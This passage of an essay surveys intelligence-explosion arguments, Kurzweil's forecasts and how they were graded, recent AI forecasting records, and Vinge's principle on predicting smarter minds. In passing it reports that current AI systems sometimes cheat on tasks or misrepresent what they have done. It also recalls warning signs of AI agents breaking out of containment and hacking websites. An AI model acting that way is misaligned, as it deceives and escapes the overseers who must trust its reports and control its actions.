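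Hanson's example is good evidence that improvements get harder to find, but weaker evidence about a loop in which machines do all the research. Faster chips helped the engineers, but people still did much of the thinking, and a new generation of chips did not double the number of engineers or how fast they thought. Yudkowsky makes the same reply about history in general. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but none let people enlarge or rewire their brains. Once AI does all the research, every improvement in software adds to the workforce, and the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1.

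To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in research effort with past growth in the efficiency of AI software. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill did this for three subfields and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a slowdown.

The data are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their estimate of r depends on where they drew the field's boundary. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some inventions depend on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Crediting such gains to research alone makes r look too high, but most estimates leave out improvements made after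 a model's main training, which has the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence is weaker than most people realise.

To work out what the central estimates would imply, Chan and colleagues start from an estimate by Anson Ho and other colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It found that better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months, which is a little more than a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. With r at about 1.4, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within 17 months of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

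However, this calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that in the usual economic model, doubling the number makes progress less than twice as fast, because people duplicate one another's work. If it made progress exactly twice as fast and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23.

Davidson and Houlden consider a wider range of possibilities, with r between 0.4 and 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches a limit. After simulating many combinations of these values, they estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten would. GPT-2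 and ChatGPT were three years apart. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the higher figures depend heavily on guesses about the distant limits.

### Waiting for experiments, partners and factories

The philosopher Max More, another commentator in 1998, thought that fast minds would spend much of their time waiting. They would still have to run experiments, and to change anything outside their computers they would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, all working at their own pace. He expected an impressive surge of progress, spread over years or longer.

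How far More is right depends on the field. Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be held back by a shortage of telescope time, but mathematicians are limited almost entirely by thought. Most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests to Yudkowsky that thinking limits their work more than equipment does. But if AI removed that limit, equipment would become the next one, and better equipment takes time to build.

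Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might find a way round this. If it could work out the structures of proteins by thought alone, he argued, it could order custom proteins from laboratories and soon have molecular machines. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins, but the molecular machines have not followed. This does not refute him, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, but it shows that predicting structures was not the only obstacle.

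Experiments in AI research are mostly training runs, so the scarce input is computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this with a standard economic formula for two inputs, here thinking and computing power. The formula's parameter ρ is negative when neither input is much use without the other. If ρ = −0.2 and the two inputs count equally, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) = 2^5 = 32 times as fast. That would still be about thirty years of progress in one. The research group Epoch AI, which has pressed the objection that computing power will limit progress, knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, Chan and colleagues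 think software alone probably could not produce an explosion.

The supply of computing power could also grow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build AI. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect companies to automate the loops in that order and estimate the chance that progress would accelerate as each loop joins the others.

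| Loops in operation | Delay in the newest loop | Gain in effective computing power from the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 10^13 | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | 10^6 | 75% |
| All three | Years to build factories | 10^5 on Earth | 90% |

The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table partly because, in physical production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials last. So if an explosion didn't happen in software, one could still happen later through factories, but it would probably be less sudden.

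Ord analyses these delays by dividing progress into rounds, in each of which one generation of AI produces the next. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, as the ever-shorter doublings of hyperbolic growth do. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit, because their total length grows without limit. If every round must take at least some fixed time, even enormous improvements in each round cannot make capability infinite in a finite time.

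Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He suggests that progress might then start as exponential growth at the speed of human research. The growth rate would climb as machines take over and the rounds shorten, then settle at a much higher level set by the speed of machines. Growth would finally level off as AI approaches some limit. More's objection fits this picture fairly well, since delays would stop the acceleration, but perhaps only after progress had become much faster than today.

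### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge raised an objection himself by imagining how an analyst in 2050 might explain why the Singularity never came and why this had been obvious all along. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement in hardware would add that amount only about 20 times. People would keep trying to build larger systems, and the systems would keep failing. Vinge suggested that later analysts might see the Y2K problem, the inability of many old programs to handle dates after 1999, as the first famous case.

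Vinge did not present the Counterpoint as a true principle, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" quantitatively. Ord's example of chess programs shows why that matters. The programs have improved by roughly equal steps on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Because progress that is slow on one scale can be explosive on another, the Counterpoint has little predictive value until someone specifies the scale.

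Vinge proposed a way to tell which future was coming. He would bet on the Counterpoint if people kept building large systems by conventional engineering, with every behaviour determined in advance. If they turned to less deterministic methods that resembled biology, he would expect the Singularity, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, and which have become more capable as computing power has grown. The Counterpoint therefore now looks unlikely by Vinge's test.

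### AI doing AI research

Another symptom Vinge told people to watch for was an end to severe shortages of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations. AI has begun to supply some of that labour. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

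The tasks have become longer as well. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and they can now complete some that take hours or days. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that AI can handle, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three since 2024. If the recent trend continued, AI would complete projects that take people several months by mid-2028. Ord points out that METR's tasks extend only to 16 hours of human work. Even an infinite score would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

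Writing code is only part of research, and the evidence on the rest is mixed. AI systems have found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety than human experts did. An automated pipeline has produced ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

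The work people still do greatly limits the speed of the loop. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. This is a simplification, since people also use AI in their share of the work, but it explains how machines can write most of the code without setting off an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting close.

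### What speed does to foresight

If ten years of progress happened in one, forecasts that had been useful for ten years ahead would be out of date after one. Forecasters could predict fewer years ahead, but still just as many steps of progress as before.

Faster progress would give people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Vinge imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence and taking very big risks in the final hours. Some consequences of speed are predictable. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues note, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Faster progress would therefore tend to favour the attacker.

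Yudkowsky introduces the subject with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and Fermi correctly predicted that the reaction would keep growing. It doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could have predicted that growth too, but his team would have had only 1.4 seconds to stop the reaction before the fourteenth doubling. He could make his prediction because he understood uranium. Nobody understands AI nearly as well, and that would be a problem however fast AI improved.

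## Kurzweil's curves and the record of dated forecasts

Ray Kurzweil thinks people can date the arrival of superintelligence long before they understand how to build it. As an inventor in the 1970s, he came to believe that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, so he began collecting data on how fast technologies improve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

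### The price curve

His best-known graph, which also appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), shows how many calculations per second $1,000 has bought since about 1900. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the number by the same factor, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. The machines plotted belong to five successive technologies, of which Moore's law covers only the last: electromechanical calculators, then computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

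The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* compares a mobile phone with a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had in 1965, which filled its own building and cost $11 million in 2008 money. Four decades later, the computer in a phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. That billionfold gain in computing power per dollar is 30 doublings, or one about every 16 months. The article forecasts another billionfold gain within 25 years, which would need a doubling every ten months.

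Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up like this because cheaper computing attracts more money for research. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a few projects, and by 2005 its revenue was over a trillion dollars a year.

Each technology on the graph follows an S-curve and hardly improves once it nears its limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and transistors, which need no vacuum, replaced them. Kurzweil argues that an approaching limit gives companies a reason to fund a replacement, so a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he argues that each stage of evolution or technology produces more capable methods, which the next stage builds on. He was therefore confident that computing would keep accelerating after Moore's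 law ended, and expected three-dimensional circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips.

Nobody can forecast which laboratory will make the next advance. Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas, in which the path of a single molecule is unpredictable but the pressure follows simple laws. If the comparison holds, a forecaster needs to know only that enough inventors are trying, not what they will think of.

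### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what a human brain does would take about 10^16 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected researchers to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a stronger version of his prediction, that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

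He reached 2045 by asking when computers would dwarf human thought instead of just matching it. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second make 10^26 for the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all those brains together, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars (10^12) a year on computers. One year's new computers would then perform

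(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35

calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains. He counted this as a billionfold gain in intelligence, which assumes that more calculations mean proportionally more intelligence.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his billionfold threshold, which is a matter of judgement, and a different threshold would move the date by years. The curve has no special feature that year, and Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates stay finite, unlike those of a hyperbola. By his figures, the computers made in a single year would match all human brains combined in the early 2030s, but he did not think this would expand human intelligence enough to count as the Singularity.

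The date also depends heavily on how often the computing that $1,000 buys doubles. Going from 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2053, and at one every two years, in 2086.

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology, and does not picture all this computing power as a rival species. Nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would link neurons to artificial intelligence. The biological part of a person's mind would keep roughly its present capacity while the artificial part at least doubled in power every year, so most human thinking would eventually be artificial. After the Singularity, he wrote, there would be no distinction between human and machine.

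### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

Kurzweil also compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. His first book, written in the 1980s, ended with machines indistinguishable from people, and he found it hard at the time to look any further. Yet *The Singularity Is Near* describes the period after 2045 at length. He expects virtual reality generated inside the nervous system, lives as long as people want, and a civilisation that turns the matter around it into computers and then spreads through the universe.

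He resolves this tension partly by making the horizon depend on the observer. He expects change to seem like a break in history only to people with unenhanced minds. Those who merge with machines will become smarter as the world speeds up, so they'll still be able to follow it. Bostrom likewise observes that a prediction horizon depends on who is predicting.

That does not help anyone writing in 2005, and here Kurzweil relies on abstraction. He finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the horizon, and thinks people can still "make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". In effect, he rejects the strong claim that nothing can be predicted but accepts the milder claim that prediction is difficult.

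Abstraction supports some of Kurzweil's statements better than others. Physics gives some reason to expect that an expanding civilisation would want matter and energy for its computers, whoever ran it. There is less support for his statement that superhuman intelligences will seem like "devoted servants" to people who choose not to merge with machines, because it depends on what those minds will want. He argues that they will grow out of human civilisation and so will still be human. This argument is much weaker if engineers build superintelligence as a separate machine. Today's leading AI systems are separate machines, but engineers train them largely on human writing, so some of the continuity he expected may survive. Kurzweil also acknowledged that the Singularity would make people better at acting on their destructive inclinations.

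### Has the curve held?

Critics object that every exponential in the real world eventually flattens, as population growth did. Kurzweil accepts this for each technology but thinks the limits for computing as a whole are far away. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 operations per second. This shows that computing has room to improve, but not that a new technology will be ready when the old one reaches its limit.

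In his earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that nanotube lattices would be a common form of computer circuitry by 2019, but manufacturers still make their chips from silicon. Supercomputers passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, only a year behind his schedule, but computing per dollar has fallen further behind. In 2020, a $699 graphics card performed about 30 trillion ordinary calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he had expected. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which the card did several times faster, but that closes only part of the gap.

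Kurzweil's claim extends beyond computing. He thinks the rate of technical change in general doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. His evidence is a graph of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, which plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, but only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line.

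Critics accused Kurzweil of picking the milestones to fit. He replied by plotting fifteen lists of key events, most of them compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more but followed the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters, and the line appeared again.

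This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose an unrepresentative list, but all the compilers were looking back from the present and knew recent history in the most detail. The graph also tends to show acceleration whatever happened. The gap between two past events can never be longer than the time since the earlier one, so recent events must have short gaps. Someone in 1900 who listed more events from recent centuries than from ancient ones would have drawn a similar line, with change apparently accelerating towards 1900. Modis himself thought that the milestones fitted an S-curve and that change would soon begin to slow.

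Critics also object that cheaper hardware doesn't supply the software for a mind. Kurzweil replied that software improves too. In 2002 a chess program called Deep Fritz played about as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, on roughly a hundredth of the computing power. He expected brain scans to supply the rest of the software. But neuroscientists still don't have the detailed understanding of every brain region that he predicted they would have within two decades, and brain scanning has contributed little to today's neural networks.

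Kurzweil was broadly right that machines would approach human ability in the 2020s, though mostly wrong about how. Hardware prices fell more slowly than he expected, but companies bought far more hardware and found much better ways to train neural networks. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, that will be only modest evidence for his 2045 date for the Singularity, because the later date depends on hardware prices falling as fast as he projected.

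### Scoring his predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of those for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as saying that 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for an accuracy of 86%. Kurzweil had earlier counted 89 out of 108 as "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. The total number of predictions probably changed because he divided the text into predictions differently.

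Independent graders were much less generous. Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The New Atlantis highlighted one of his examples, a prediction that the falling prices in computing would spread to the rest of the economy. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions and published their verdicts in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*. A second panel later graded the predictions for 2019.

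| Predictions for | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| 2009 | Volunteers | About as many right as wrong |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% true or weakly true, 65% false or weakly false, 10% undecided |

Some of the disagreement about the 2009 predictions arises because a single sentence can make several claims. If two of three claims are true, the sentence might count as a success, a failure or three separate predictions. Commenters on Armstrong's results also suspected that Kurzweil thinks new technologies are more widespread than they are, while graders sometimes haven't heard of products that already exist. Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were harder to make, since they looked twenty years ahead instead of ten, and they did much worse than his 2009 predictions. Volunteers graded both sets, so these differences in grading cannot explain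 the drop.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies of how reliable such forecasts are. Luu is harsher overall, recalling in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that he found the futurists he had graded, including Kurzweil, "generally wrong" in both their results and their reasoning.

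Many of the worst failures involved virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected to be part of everyday life by 2019. He also predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote by then, which was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology for remote meetings had existed for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. A curve of computing power can show roughly when a product will become possible, but not whether people will want it.

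Biology shows another limit. In 1990 many biochemists doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years, since they had just spent a year on a ten-thousandth of it. The speed of sequencing grew exponentially, and the project finished early. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, guessed that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil applied the same reasoning he had used for the genome and said five to ten years. More than twenty years later, effective weight-loss drugs exist, but they work mainly by making people want to eat less. Better machines can speed up DNA sequencing enormously, but testing whether a drug works safely in people takes years.

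Some readers of the grades suspected that Kurzweil gets everything right except the pace. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be true by 2039.

### Older dates and their warning signs

Others put dates on superintelligence before Kurzweil did, and some made bolder forecasts. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

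Vinge gave exact years because of a joke by the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. Nobody can show that a forecast was wrong if its date keeps moving forward. Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence for Platt's point. They collected dated predictions of human-level AI from several decades and found that both experts and amateurs most often put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's window will close in four years.

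Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. He expected machines to automate increasingly skilled work, ideas to spread faster, and even radical ideas to become commonplace quickly. He thought hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s if the Singularity was not going to happen. If it did happen, he thought it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. Automation has clearly reached skilled work, including AI research, but his prediction about the spread of ideas is too vague to test. The hardware sign was sensible but misleading, because AI kept improving even as the decline in hardware prices slowed.

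Sceptics had a more concrete list of warning signs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that about twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They said people would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and then AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems. Aaronson argues that the signs have now appeared, and he is impatient with people who respond to each one by choosing a harder test.

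The sceptics' signs are useful because they are hard to mistake, but they show only the order of events, not the dates. Someone who sees a Millennium Problem solved still doesn't know whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

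More recent forecasts are easier to judge because the forecasters chose measures with numerical results. In October, Todd (2026) checked eighteen months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI, had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). He expected faster AI progress than most of the panel, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, was still far too low.

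| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
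| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

Todd traces his errors to two main causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

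Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low, though, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

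AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September were wrong. These included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and exceed any human's intelligence by the end of that year. Only the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and selecting loud predictions favors ones that are too bold. Still, the failures show why so many people thought AI was overhyped even as its test scores rose faster than most forecasters expected.

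### The surprise in mathematics

The largest misses came in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem was about 2054. Twenty-one months after the survey, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted something like it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

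Hundreds more results followed, which suggests the first was not a fluke. In October OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

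djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the recent pace was about sixteen times as fast. The gains were not confined to finding counterexamples, which can sometimes settle a general claim with a single case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade.

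In late 2024, then, a typical AI researcher could not reliably predict AI progress in mathematics even two years ahead. That is good evidence against trusting any exact date for superintelligence, whether 2027 or 2045. It is also evidence against treating slow past progress as a safe guide, since the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late.

But forecasters who extended the faster trend came much closer, and *AI 2027* got the general course of events roughly right, though it predicted them somewhat too early. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Mathematics may have advanced especially fast because a computer can check many proofs, so an AI can practise without waiting for experimental results or customer feedback. This resembles the pattern in Kurzweil's record, where reading genomes advanced faster than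 developing drugs, and remote meetings became possible long before they became normal.

These forecasts all concern systems that people trained and measured with tests that people chose, so their record doesn't show whether anyone can predict what happens after superintelligence. A trend in test scores might continue, speed up or lose its meaning once machines more capable than any researcher design their successors. Timing is also only one part of a forecast, as Wood's example of the randomly triggered bomb shows. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 were wrong about the date, but mathematicians already knew exactly what a solution would have to prove.

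## Why a smarter mind's choices are hard to predict

Vinge called the future unknowable mainly because he thought people cannot work out what a mind much smarter than their own will do. He first met this problem as a writer. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", his story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. John Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a page on a reference site about AI safety, reprints Vinge's account of the letter.

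Vinge thought the lesson applied beyond fiction. He wrote that a bright person like Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that people who try to imagine minds greater than their own are in much the same position as the dog.

### The argument from copying

Yudkowsky later turned the lesson into a rule for writers, Vinge's law, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The general form, often called Vinge's principle, is about predicting a smarter mind's choices, as when a club player tries to predict a chess champion's moves.

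1. The champion chooses better moves than the club player.
2. If the club player could predict every move the champion would make, in any position, the club player could make the same moves.
3. The club player would then play at least as well as the champion.

The third statement contradicts the first, so the club player cannot predict every move.

This argument works, but it shows only that the club player will miss some moves, not how many. Someone who foresaw 39 of the champion's 40 moves might still lose because of the one they missed. Single moves are often easy to predict, for example when the champion is in check and has only one legal move.

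The argument also assumes that the club player has no help. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Running a second copy of Deep Blue would be quicker, but then Deep Blue, the better player, would be making the prediction.

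Finally, the game must be too complicated for the club player to play perfectly. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if it has too many possible strategies for people to find the best ones, as in chess, or if its known rules set no firm limit on what anyone could achieve, as in geopolitics. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because most adults can learn to play it perfectly. A superintelligence could never beat them, and they would know which moves it could make without losing. Richness also depends on the player. Draughts is still rich for people, even though computers solved it in 2007, because no person can remember the solution.

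### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess machine to show how little one can learn about a game from a forecast of the next move. White has 20 legal first moves. Suppose Deep Blue plays White against a beginner who has no idea which move it will choose and so gives each one a 5% chance. These probabilities are well calibrated, because if the beginner did the same in every position with 20 legal moves, Deep Blue would play exactly one of the 20 moves rated at 5% each time.

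RandomBlue is a hypothetical program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the beginner would have given for Deep Blue. The beginner's forecast for its next move is the same as for Deep Blue, 5% for each possibility. But the beginner should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

If half the legal moves in each position were blunders, RandomBlue would get through ten turns without a blunder only once in 1,024 games, while Deep Blue would almost always manage it. A stronger player would make better forecasts, and RandomBlue would play better as a result. But if those forecasts still gave blunders a 5% total chance on every turn, RandomBlue would make at least one in 87% of 40-move games.

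Chess has no hidden information, so the rules determine which moves are good, but the beginner cannot work out everything that follows from them. The 5% means something different for each program because only Deep Blue's choice depends on the facts the beginner is missing. The beginner's belief that Deep Blue will win is therefore separate knowledge about how it chooses, which no list of probabilities for its next move contains.

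A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others, so when it plays one that a human expert thought very unlikely, the expert should suspect that the move is better than it looks and become more pessimistic about winning. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it was chosen at random and is probably bad.

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a famous move that astonished the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators. It was the 37th move of their second game, which AlphaGo won. In the fourth game AlphaGo played several strange moves that were bad, and it lost. A surprising move is evidence of hidden strength only to the extent that the player is reliable.

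Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do next while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve. As someone becomes more confident that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its exact moves and more sure that it will win.

### From moves to outcomes

The strong unpredictability claim also assumes that if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, nobody can predict what the world will be like afterwards. Chess is a counterexample, because a novice who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will win.

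In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any given position, he could only guess the move that seemed best to him, whichever of them was playing. He would make the same guess for both players but still bet on Kasparov to win.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He does not need to know the city himself, or even where the journey starts.

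A commenter on the essay was not surprised that an outcome can be predictable when the steps leading to it are not. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Another objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, with no intelligence involved. But if someone blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, while a driver who finds a road closed takes another road to the same destination.

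We can make forecasts of this kind without insight into superior minds if we have good reason to think that something will keep adjusting its actions until it reaches a particular result, and that it has the means to do so. For example, a thermostat lacks the means to warm a room if the boiler is broken.

### Away from the chessboard

A defender of the strong claim can reply that games make prediction too easy. People know Deep Blue's goal, the moves the rules allow and how often it has won. Outside games, they might not know a superintelligence's goals, options or track record.

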